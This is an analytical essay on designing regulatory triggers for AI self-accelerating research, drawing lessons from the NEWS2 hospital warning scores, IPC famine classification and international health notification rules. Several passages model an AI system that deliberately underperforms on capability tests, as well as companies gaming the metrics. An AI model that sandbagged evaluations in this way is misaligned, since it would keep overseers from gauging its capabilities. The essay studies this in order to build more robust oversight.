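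Honestly reported figures can also mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. A company that splits the passage into 100 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 130 would report 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same test text.

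Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. On questions with two options, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 is never wrong, and its average loss is 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the other gets 10% wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

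Kaplan's third concern is that limiting the text-prediction stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

A limit on perplexity would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the Epoch index rises 52% as fast at constant perplexity as at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that ratio held for a frontier rising 15.5 points a year, the rise would slow to about 8 points a year, close to the pace before April 2024. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to the leading companies, particularly once a limit left them no other way to improve. Larsen and colleagues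 conclude that the limit would be good but less good than other proposals, and could be one part of a larger set.

Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work deserves at least as much attention as model performance. For a self-acceleration trigger, AI's share deserves more attention than performance, because perplexity would fall the same way whether people or AI found the improvement.

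### What a hard floor does to an index

A designer can keep an index and add a floor to limit how far one score can offset another. The next table uses the arithmetic mean of coding, speed-up and agent compute share, with a cut-off of 45. One version adds a blocking floor, which stops the trigger from firing if speed-up is below 30. The other adds a firing floor, which fires the trigger if coding reaches 90, whatever the mean.

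| Coding, speed-up, compute share | Mean | Index alone | With blocking floor | With firing floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 95, 20, 35 | 50 | Fires | No | Fires |
| 80, 29, 29 | 46 | Fires | No | Fires |
| 80, 31, 27 | 46 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 92, 10, 15 | 39 | No | No | Fires |

The blocking floor separates the even company from the uneven one, which the mean alone could not do. But it also makes the result change abruptly at the floor. The third and fourth companies are almost identical, yet they get different results because their speed-ups differ by two points.

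Whether a floor is worth having depends on how likely a single reading is to be badly wrong. In the earlier bell-curve example, readings had a mean of 0 without self-acceleration and 2.12 with it, and averaging all three gave a hit rate of 0.96. Now suppose the coding reading is 3 too high, perhaps because a developer trained its model on the test tasks.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarm rate when coding reads 3 too high |
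|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.96 | 0.028 | 0.43 |
| Average, with speed-up of at least 0 | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.31 |
| Average, with speed-up of at least 1 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Two-of-three | 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.18 |

The plain average is the most accurate rule when every reading is reliable, and the least accurate when one is not. A floor at 1 cuts the false alarms from a bad coding score by more than two thirds but misses 11 more cases of self-acceleration in every hundred. The two-of-three rule gives most of that protection, because no single reading can trigger it, however high, and it misses fewer cases than the floor. A regulator that trusts its figures should therefore average them. If companies supply the figures and have reasons to distort them, the two-of-three rule is safer.

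A firing floor guards against a reading that is too low. If self-acceleration is under way and a model deliberately underperforms on the coding test, making its reading 3 too low, the average catches only 51% of cases. Letting the trigger fire whenever the speed-up reading reaches 2.5, whatever the average, raises that to 59%, while the ordinary false alarm rate rises from 2.8% to 3.2%. Hospitals have tried the same kind of rule, under which staff can call a doctor for one very abnormal vital sign even if the patient's total score is low.

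## Hospital early warning scores: a weighted total with a single-sign override

Hospital warning scores have a track record that AI triggers lack. Nurses have applied them to millions of sets of vital signs, and researchers can look up which patients then died or needed intensive care. The British score adds up weighted points for each vital sign but also triggers on a single extreme sign, so its record provides a measurement of the drawbacks of such an override.

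### How NEWS2 works

The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), helps hospital staff notice that a patient is getting worse. Under the rules in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a nurse gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points.

| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
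|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not alert |
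| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The nurse adds up the points, and the total determines the response. A single sign with 3 points has a response of its own.

| Result | How often staff repeat the readings | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse |
| Any one sign scores 3 | Every hour | The patient's medical team, which decides whether to escalate |
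| Total of 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician trained in acute illness, urgently |
| Total of 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical care skills, as an emergency |

Two invented patients show what the override does. Both are alert, breathe 16 times a minute and need no extra oxygen.

| Sign | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
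| Systolic blood pressure | 88 | 3 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Temperature | 36.8 | 0 | 38.4 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | | 4 |

If only the total counted, a nurse would assess both patients and check them again within six hours. Because of the override, patient A instead gets hourly checks and a review by the medical team. Patient B does not, but one more point, such as for a pulse of 112, would bring an urgent assessment.

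The first version, released in 2012, included the override because its designers feared that a low total could lead staff to ignore one dangerous value. A dangerous value can leave the total low because the score caps each sign at 3 points. Pulses of 135 and 190 both score 3, and neither can bring the total to 5 without points from other signs. The index in the running example has the opposite problem. It has no such cap, so one very high reading can trigger it alone.

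A rule based only on single signs would miss even more serious cases. A patient with 2 points on every line except consciousness has a total of 12, far into the emergency range, without any extreme value.

### The measured cost of the override

The override was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because staff had to treat any sign scoring 3 like a total of 5 and call a doctor. The designers agreed on this rule using clinical judgment. They took the points, with small changes, from an earlier score whose total was meant to predict death within 24 hours. Nobody chose the points so that a single 3 would mean more than a 2 and a 1 together.

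Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, tested the override on 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth, England. They checked whether a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned admission to intensive care followed within 24 hours of each set. Very ill patients have their signs taken more often, so the researchers estimated risk from one set drawn at random from each stay, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. At the time, the hospital required staff to escalate only at a total of 6 or more, so the override had not affected the outcomes.

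The next table shows the odds of any of these outcomes, compared with the odds at a total of 5.

| Total | One sign scores 3 | No sign scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Patients like A did somewhat worse than patients like B, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the total had a larger effect, roughly doubling the risk. The 2012 rule therefore treated patients like A as if they had a total of 5, although their odds of a bad outcome were about half those of patients with that total. It also required a doctor for patients with a total of 3 and one extreme sign (0.25) but not for patients like B (0.41), though that difference wasn't significant either.

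Jarvis and colleagues then worked out what each rule would have meant for the hospital on an average day.

| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor | 220 | 307 |
| Patients detected before a bad outcome | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of such patients detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

With the total alone, doctors would answer about 74 calls for every patient detected. The override adds 87 calls a day and detects about one more patient every 11 days, or roughly 1,000 calls for each extra patient. If each call took a doctor 15 minutes, that would be 250 hours of work. The override is therefore worthwhile only if missing such a patient is worse than about 1,000 unnecessary calls. Even this comparison assumes that the call would have helped and that nobody would have noticed the patient without it.

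The override's extra alarms were only slightly better than random selection at identifying patients at risk. A total of 5 or more flagged 7.5% of all sets and 70.5% of those that came before a bad outcome, so the flagged patients had 9.4 times the average risk. The override flagged another 3.8% of all sets and another 4.7% of those that came before a bad outcome, so these patients had only 1.2 times the average risk.

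The override also added less in the full data (2.7 percentage points) than in the random draws (4.7). Staff took about 20 sets of readings per stay, and a total that was too low in the morning often passed 5 by the evening, which left fewer patients for the override to catch.

These results may understate the value of the override. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and a blood pressure of 88 worries people more than four slightly abnormal readings do. Prompt treatment would then have prevented some of the bad outcomes that would otherwise have followed an extreme sign. The data also come from one hospital, and several of the researchers had helped design NEWS or its predecessor.

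Jarvis and colleagues suggested keeping an override but moving it to more extreme values, perhaps ones that carry the same risk as a total of 5. A temperature of 35.0°C or below was the only existing cut-off with a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. Alternatively, they suggested that an extreme sign could lead to more frequent readings but not to a call.

The Royal College of Physicians cited these figures in 2017 when it stopped treating a lone 3 like a total of 5. A lone 3 still leads to hourly readings and a medical review, so the override remains in a weaker form. The same revision gave 3 points to new confusion, which extended the override to more patients. The Portsmouth figures therefore describe only the 2012 override, and the current one could produce more alarms or fewer.

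### Rules that use single signs only

Many hospitals, especially in the United States and Australia, use an any-of rule instead of a total. Staff call a medical emergency team when any one sign passes a limit, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90, or when they are seriously worried.

*A comparison of the ability of the physiological components of Medical Emergency Team criteria* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2016) tested 44 published lists of such limits against NEWS, using 2.2 million sets of vital signs from 103,998 later admissions to the same hospital. One of the lists came in three versions, from loose to strict, which makes it easy to compare with different NEWS totals. In the table, the hit rate is the share of sets that set off an alarm, counting only sets taken within 24 hours before a bad outcome.

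| Version of the list | Hit rate | False alarm rate | NEWS total | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 55.7% | 13.0% | 5 or more | 66.8% | 8.6% |
| Standard | 42.4% | 4.7% | 6 or more | 56.0% | 4.8% |
| Strict | 32.7% | 2.6% | 7 or more | 44.5% | 2.6% |

At about the same false alarm rate, the weighted total catches 12 to 14 more cases in every hundred than an any-of rule. Adjusting the limits doesn't eliminate the difference, and none of the other lists did better than NEWS. This is probably because illness usually disturbs several signs a little before it disturbs any one a lot, and an any-of rule ignores small changes.

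Smith and colleagues left staff concern out of the comparison because hospitals that use NEWS can act on it too. Their group overlaps with that of Jarvis and colleagues, and a score may do best in the hospital where its predecessor was built. But Liu, Lu and colleagues compared five points-based scores on 1.5 million hospitalisations in two US states, and NEWS was best at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care.

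The exact points given to each sign seem to matter less than adding the signs together. In *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015), Jarvis and colleagues simplified 36 published scores to a count of abnormal signs, because staff often make mistakes when they add up points. The simplified NEWS did better than every score except the full NEWS, though it might create much more work.

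### Evidence in favour of single signs

Two more recent studies favour single signs, but both have weaknesses. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (2020) covers 1,586 patients whom staff had already sorted into the two most urgent groups. The department's single-sign system was more strongly associated with death than any NEWS2 cut-off, with an odds ratio of 1.7, but the confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 2.7 and both methods predicted poorly. The single-sign system also had the strongest association with critical care in the department, but the department was already using it, so its alarms may have led to some of that care.

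*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital near Chicago that calls a team for any one of 14 signs. Of 182 calls, 67% ended with the patient moving to a higher level of care, yet 87% of the patients had a NEWS total of only 0 to 4.

This comparison is biased against NEWS. The study includes only patients for whom the single-sign system had fired, so it can't show which patients that system missed. The researchers also seem to have given NEWS points only to the signs that set off the call. If so, mild changes in other signs added nothing to the total, and a low total was almost guaranteed. The hospital's low rate of cardiac arrests, 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, is based on three arrests and has no comparison group.

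The study is more convincing as evidence that a total can't make up for signals left out of it. Nearly half of the signs that led to a call were ones that NEWS doesn't measure, and the second most common was a "condition of concern".

### Scores based on machine learning

A computer can learn from past patients how much each reading should count, given the patient's other readings. A very low blood pressure could count heavily in one patient and less in another, without a separate override. eCARTv5, a score of this kind, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

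*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* compares eCARTv5 with NEWS by how often each gives a higher score to a reading that came before a deterioration than to one that did not. eCARTv5 did so 83% of the time and NEWS 77%. At its moderate-risk threshold, however, eCARTv5 still caught only 52% of cases, and 91% of its alarms were false.

A machine-learning score does not always beat a simple weighted total. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. An eCART model performed best, but NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, beat the other two AI scores. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the EDI, one of the AI scores that NEWS beat.

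### What staff do with the alarms

All of these comparisons assume that staff respond when a score reaches the threshold. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, checked this for 765 admissions to the respiratory wards of a hospital trust in Nottingham, England. Outside office hours, a quarter of all readings had a total of 5 or more, and only 6.5% of those led to an urgent medical review. Some of the others didn't need one, for instance because the patient already had a treatment plan. But when a quarter of readings reach the threshold, it no longer decides which patients get an urgent review, and experienced nurses have to choose among the patients it flags.

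The nurses based their decisions to ask for a review partly on single signs. At a total of 4, they asked for one in 4.7% of cases if one sign scored 3, and in 0.7% if none did. Staff therefore give a single high-scoring sign extra weight of their own, and much more than the Portsmouth risks support. They also paid attention to trends. NEWS2 gives the same 2 points to all patients on the highest level of oxygen, but 16% of their readings led to a review if the need for oxygen had just risen, compared with 4.7% if it was stable.

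Reviews that staff requested at totals below 5 were more likely to change treatment than those requested at exactly 5, of which 38% did. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff may request many reviews at 5 to follow the protocol, and those below 5 because they are worried about the patient.

Better detection has not clearly saved lives. Gazmuri and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review that concluded that warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions.

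### What carries over to AI self-acceleration

Jarvis and colleagues judged the override separately from the rest of the rule, counting only the alarms it added and the cases those alarms caught. This method is the most useful thing to borrow, because a rule with a good weighted total can work well even if its override is useless. A regulator considering a firing floor on, say, task length should judge it the same way.

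The Portsmouth result itself applies less well to AI triggers, because patients don't manipulate their blood pressure. In the earlier bell-curve example, a firing floor on research speed-up added 8 percentage points to the hit rate when a model deliberately underperformed on the coding test. With undistorted readings, it adds only 0.1 points, which is as poor a trade-off as the hospital's. With a 5% prior, the floor is worth adding against an underperforming model even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but with undistorted readings a miss would have to be about 75 times as bad. Whether an AI trigger should have a floor therefore depends mainly on how likely someone is to distort the other signals.

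A floor may also be more useful for AI companies because regulators would measure them less often. A hospital patient whose total is too low to trigger a response gets another reading within hours, while a company reviewed every quarter gets one after three months. The alternative that Jarvis and colleagues proposed suits this case well. If only the floor fires, the regulator could move the company from quarterly to monthly readings, and save inspections and pauses for when the index fires too.

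The Royal College of Physicians also tells staff that concern about a patient always overrides the score. An AI trigger could give inspectors, and perhaps a company's own researchers, the same right to demand a review when the figures look normal. The Nottingham data suggest that people use this right fairly well, at least when they see the patient every day.

Hospitals can test a floor against patient outcomes, but no one has a set of confirmed cases of AI self-acceleration to test one on. The Portsmouth figures imply about 1,560 patients with bad outcomes in 16 months, and even these were too few to settle whether an extreme sign adds risk among patients with the same total score. If a floor caught an extra 2.7% of self-acceleration cases, as it did of bad outcomes in Portsmouth, a regulator would need about 110 confirmed cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one that only the floor had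 caught. A dangerous blood pressure stays the same for decades, but the AI signals would change several times before a regulator had that many cases.

A floor's false alarms are much easier to measure than its benefit, because they can be counted without any real cases of acceleration. A regulator could apply a proposed floor to each company's readings up to early 2024 and count how often it fires. AI systems were too weak in those years to have doubled the pace of research, so any alarm would be false, and a floor that fired more than once or twice would be set too low.

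## Famine classification: three conditions that must hold together

Hospitals can let one extreme sign override the total because a false alarm takes up little of a doctor's time. A famine finding has much larger consequences, and the experts who make it follow an all-of rule. They use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies jointly run. It grades hunger in an area from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (famine).

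### Three thresholds and a review

FEWS NET (2024), a famine early warning network that belongs to the IPC partnership, lists the conditions for famine. All of them must hold in the same area:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

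The current rulebook is the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). It replaced all earlier versions, and the IPC's website still listed it in October 2026.

The threshold for deaths is very high, since at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, 7.3% of the population would die in a year. The malnutrition threshold is 30% when analysts use children's weight for their height, and 15% when they have only measurements of upper-arm circumference.

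The IPC uses "Famine" for an area and "Catastrophe" for a household in the same condition. Households can be in Catastrophe where there is no famine, either because they make up less than 20% of the population or because malnutrition or deaths have not reached the thresholds (IPC, 2025).

Analysts cannot announce a famine until a Famine Review Committee has examined the evidence, which takes two to three weeks. This review is required, like the agreement of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but most of the committee's members are outsiders from universities and research centres.

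### Why all three must hold

A famine finding has to withstand governments that want to reject it, and it can also be used in court. In a 2024 order on Gaza, the International Court of Justice relied on an IPC brief that described famine there as imminent. According to TWAILR's *Global Starvation Governance and International Law*, no international court had used the IPC in a decision before.

Each condition on its own could have a cause other than famine. An epidemic can push deaths above the threshold even where food is plentiful, and a failed harvest can leave people very hungry while aid keeps them alive. If all three conditions hold, the simplest explanation is that lack of food is causing malnutrition and malnutrition is causing deaths.

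The three conditions are therefore stages of one process rather than independent measurements of the same thing. They usually cross their thresholds in a known order, so the delay caused by requiring all three is predictable.

### Deaths come last

In past famines, deaths passed their threshold 4 to 12 weeks after malnutrition did, according to FEWS NET's *Famine is now occurring in northern Gaza* (2025). A rule that requires all the conditions to hold can't trigger until deaths have also passed their threshold.

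The rule guarantees that many people die before a famine is declared. In a population of one million, the death-rate threshold amounts to 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 a month. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* cites an estimate of about 256,000 deaths from food insecurity in Somalia in 2010–2012, half of them children under five, and describes the response as delayed and politically constrained. The UN declared a famine in July 2011, about halfway through that period.

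The level of the threshold adds to the delay in some places. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports on an argument in The Lancet that mass starvation can go unclassified for long periods because the IPC uses an absolute death rate it developed for rural Africa. The threshold is about 6 times the usual rate where 12 in every 1,000 people normally die each year, but about 18 times where only 4 do, as in many younger or healthier populations.

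Sudan is a current example. In October 2026, IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition was above the famine threshold in two South Darfur camps and that child deaths in the surveyed camps had reached emergency levels. The malnutrition figures alone would have triggered an any-of rule, but the IPC's alert that month warned only of a growing risk of famine.

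The delay is easy to work out for any set of signals. Suppose three signals cross their thresholds in months 2, 5 and 9 and stay above them. The weighted index in the table is the average of the three readings, each divided by its threshold, assuming each reading rises steadily from zero.

| Rule | Month in which it fires |
|---|---|
| Any-of | 2 |
| Weighted index | 4 |
| Two-of-three | 5 |
| All-of | 9 |
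| All-of, applied to a correct six-month forecast | 3 |

The index fires in month 4 because the earliest signal has reached twice its threshold by then, which makes up for the other two. A blocking floor on the slowest signal would delay any of these rules to month 9, unless the floor also used a forecast. Adding a fourth signal could delay the all-of rule further but could not make it fire earlier.

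### Where nobody can measure

The all-of rule also needs data on every condition, and the places closest to famine are often the hardest to reach. Both problems arose in Gaza in the summer of 2025. On August 22, the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Reuters (2025) reported that the IPC put the number of people in famine at 514,000. The next table compares the evidence for July and early August in four governorates.

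| Governorate | Households with very severe hunger (threshold 20%) | Child malnutrition by arm measurement (threshold 15%) | Deaths (threshold 2 per 10,000 a day) | Committee's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 36% | Above | No direct measurement, judged above | Famine |
| North Gaza | 28% | Too little data | Too little data | Not classified |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | Below | No direct measurement, judged below | Emergency (Phase 4) |
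| Khan Younis | 22% | Below | No direct measurement, judged below | Emergency (Phase 4) |

An any-of rule would have fired in all four governorates. A two-of-three rule that accepted only measured signals would have fired only in Gaza Governorate, and an all-of rule with the same restriction would not have fired anywhere.

The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse, but did not classify North Gaza. The lack of access that made conditions worse there also prevented a finding. Similarly, in Sudan in 2024, experts found famine in the Zamzam camp in Darfur but had too little data to confirm or rule it out in the Abu Shouk and Al Salam camps, according to the Food Security Portal.

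The 2021 review of Ethiopia's Tigray region found a "risk of famine" but did not find famine. The World Peace Foundation (2024) lists 336,000 deaths there for 2020–22, so the absence of a famine finding did not mean the region was safe.

Analysts can also disagree, or a government can delay their work. In South Sudan in November 2020, analysts could not agree on how many people were in Phase 5 in six counties, and a quality review then sent one of the counties, Pibor, to the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020). CNBC Africa reported that, since November 2024, the IPC's own experts have had to take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and the government interferes or delays. An AI trigger could use the same deadline for a company that assesses itself.

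### "Reasonable evidence"

In 2019 the IPC introduced a "Famine Likely" classification for places with too little evidence for a full classification, according to the WFP, the UN's food agency. Analysts now call this "famine with reasonable evidence". They must have direct evidence that two of the three thresholds have been passed, and judge from everything else they know that the third probably has been too. The finding in Gaza Governorate was of this kind.

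This is stricter than a two-of-three rule, which would still fire on hunger and malnutrition even if good data showed that deaths were low. The IPC's rule would not fire in that case, because it requires all three conditions and only lowers the standard of proof for one of them. Anthropic similarly requires AI to be a plausible cause of a doubled pace, but not a proven one.

The three equally reliable signals from earlier, each with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, can illustrate how well such a fallback works. Suppose one signal is missing and a panel of experts judges it instead, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.3.

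| Treatment of the missing signal | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right (5% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger cannot fire | 0 | 0 | No alarms |
| The other two signals are enough | 0.64 | 0.01 | 77% |
| The other two signals and the panel's judgement | 0.58 | 0.003 | 91% |
| For comparison: all three signals measured | 0.51 | 0.001 | 96% |

Even a fairly lenient panel removes most of the false alarms and loses few real cases. But the calculation assumes that the panel's errors are independent of errors in the two measured signals. A panel that infers the missing signal from the other two adds no information, so the result is the same as in the second row.

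### The dispute over Gaza

Israel asked the IPC on August 27, 2025 to retract its finding. *Politics Disguised as Science* (COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, September 11, 2025) challenged the evidence for each condition. Under an all-of rule, refuting any one condition is enough to overturn the classification.

The argument about malnutrition was over how to convert between two measures. Children's weight and height could not be surveyed in Gaza, so the committee used arm measurements from screening programmes. It relied on nine surveys from the Middle East, in which malnutrition by weight for height was about 1.9 times as common as by arm measurement. Dividing the 30% threshold for weight for height by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the standard threshold of 15% for arm measurement. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same data, which gives a threshold of 23%. Screenings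 in Gaza Governorate had found rates between 12.7% and 19.9%, so the condition could hold under the committee's ratio but not under Israel's.

The IPC Famine Review Committee replied on December 19 in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It acknowledged that different ways of averaging the surveys give somewhat different ratios, but stood by its figure of 1.9. Its best defence was that it had used the 15% threshold in Gaza since March 2024, and that in four of its five reviews it had not found famine levels of malnutrition. It could hardly have picked the threshold to get the August 2025 result. Alex de Waal, who heads the World Peace Foundation, also told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that Israel was criticising the quality of the data while blocking its collection.

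Israel also pointed out that the full published screening data for July gave an average of 12.2%, below even the 15% threshold. But malnutrition can end a month above the threshold even if the month's average is below it. The committee estimated that malnutrition was doubling about every four weeks, and at that rate an average of 12.2% would mean about 8% at the start of July and 17% at the end. Israel disputes that malnutrition rose, saying the published figures for the first and second halves of July were about the same. The committee used a later version of the data, which it had requested in half-month periods. It maintains that screening probably undercounts malnutrition because many programmes leave out children already in treatment.

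Israel objected that two July surveys had measured hunger at 36% and 12%, and that the committee had relied on the higher figure. Only that figure passes the 20% threshold.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the finding. Gaza's health ministry was recording about six deaths a day from malnutrition by mid-August, while Israel argued that a real famine would cause 100 to 200. For the true toll to be even 100 a day, the official count would have to miss 94% of these deaths. The committee gave good reasons to expect a large undercount. People were dying at home, hospitals had collapsed, and doctors were recording injuries as the cause of death in patients too malnourished to heal. But the study it cited as evidence of undercounting found that official figures captured about half of all deaths, and attributed the gap mainly to deaths from violence.

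The usual delay of 4 to 12 weeks also raises some doubt about the committee's judgment that deaths had passed their threshold by August 15. Malnutrition passed its threshold in July, so deaths would normally pass theirs between about the end of July and late October. August 15 is possible, especially after 22 months of war, but it is near the early end of that range.

In its critique, Israel also accused committee members of political bias. When a panel's judgement replaces a measurement, critics can attack the panel as well as the data. An AI trigger with a similar fallback would need rules on who may sit on the panel and a requirement that the panel publish its reasons.

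### Warnings before a famine

The IPC expects action before Phase 5. A WFP chart labels Phase 4 "the final warning for action". The IPC also publishes projections three to six months ahead, according to UN News (2024), and issues "risk of famine" warnings based on a plausible worst case.

These earlier steps avoid much of the delay. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* recounts that on July 29, 2025, the IPC issued an alert that Gaza had passed two of the three thresholds. The famine finding came 24 days later. At the rate the committee had estimated, malnutrition would rise by about 80% in that time.

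Warnings can also cover many places at once. In November 2026, UN agencies expected hunger to worsen in 16 hotspots within six months, with the gravest threats in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen (Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*). A rule strict enough to classify famine would miss most of these places until it was too late to prevent the damage.

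Early warnings have not always led to lasting action. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* describes how the IPC warned in March 2024 that famine was imminent, aid increased from May to August, and supplies then fell again. The committee found a repeating cycle in which an alert brought in more supplies, malnutrition eased slightly, and new restrictions followed. It also warned that small gains that kept an area just short of the famine thresholds could delay urgent action. A strict top level can therefore weaken the levels below it if governments treat anything short of famine as tolerable.

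Projections are also hard to grade. FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) reported that no part of Gaza was in famine by December 2025, after a ceasefire in October and better access for aid. The committee argues that a projection that leads people to prevent a famine is effective, not inaccurate. That is fair, but almost any outcome can then count as a success. The IPC partly solves this by listing the assumptions behind each projection, such as how much aid will get in. If the assumptions hold and the famine does not come, the projection was wrong. An AI regulator that acts on a forecast should also publish its assumptions, because a successful slowdown would otherwise look like a false alarm.

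### A trigger that waits for a confirmed speed-up

An AI trigger that requires high research capability, a high agent compute share and a confirmed research speed-up has the same structure as the famine rule. The speed-up, like deaths in a famine, comes last and is the hardest to measure. Suppose the three signals cross their thresholds in months 2, 5 and 9, but AI had already doubled the pace of progress in month 5. The trigger would fire in month 9, after the company had made eight months' worth of normal progress in four.

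A version of "reasonable evidence" would shorten the wait. The trigger could fire if capability and agent compute share had both passed their thresholds and an independent panel judged that the speed-up probably had too. Regulators could also borrow the "not classified" label. If a company fails to report a figure, the published result should show that it is missing, however the rule treats it, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a low reading.

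Famine analysts have seen deaths follow malnutrition many times, so when they see malnutrition they can infer deaths from it. But nobody knows how long research takes to speed up once AI agents are capable, or whether it always does. For instance, a panel that had inferred a speed-up at Google from the share of code that AI writes would have been wrong.

Deaths are also the harm that a famine warning should prevent, while a research speed-up is only a step towards possible harm. A regulator that waits for a confirmed speed-up may still have time to act, though less than usual, because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner.

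Food sent on a false alarm to an area just short of famine still feeds hungry people, but pausing a company that is not accelerating achieves very little. The case for accepting weaker evidence therefore applies better to reporting duties and inspections, which give regulators useful information even when the alarm is false.

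## International health alerts and reactor shutdown: two out of four

Most warnings don't have to meet as strict a standard as a famine finding, and a rule between any-of and all-of often suits them better. International health law and many nuclear reactors both use a two-of-four rule. In health law, officials answer four different questions about an event such as a disease outbreak, so two yes answers are two separate reasons for concern. These reactors have four sets of instruments measuring the same pressures and flows, so a second alarm helps confirm the first.

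### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. They require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about any event that might become an international health emergency. Under Annex 2 of the Regulations, officials ask four questions:

1. Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
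4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

Annex 2 also contains a firing floor, since a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. For a second list of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials only have to go through the four questions. An AI rule could borrow this weaker floor. For instance, it could require the regulator to check every signal immediately after a large jump on an outside coding test, instead of waiting for the next quarterly review.

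Notification is a mild step, because WHO's Director-General decides separately whether the event is an emergency.

### How officials answer the questions

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested the rule on the people who use it. They asked the responsible offices in 193 countries to judge ten invented events, and 142 offices (74%) did so. Seven experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them gave it. Five events were notifiable by that standard and four were not. Fewer than five experts agreed on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

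The median office recognised four of the five notifiable events, but correctly judged only two of the other four not to be notifiable. That is a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 50%, though both are rough estimates because there were only nine events.

Officials agreed on obvious answers, for example that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue fever, because Annex 2 does not specify how many cases make an outbreak serious. The risk of international spread was especially hard to judge, and accounted for five of the ten answers on which the offices were most divided.

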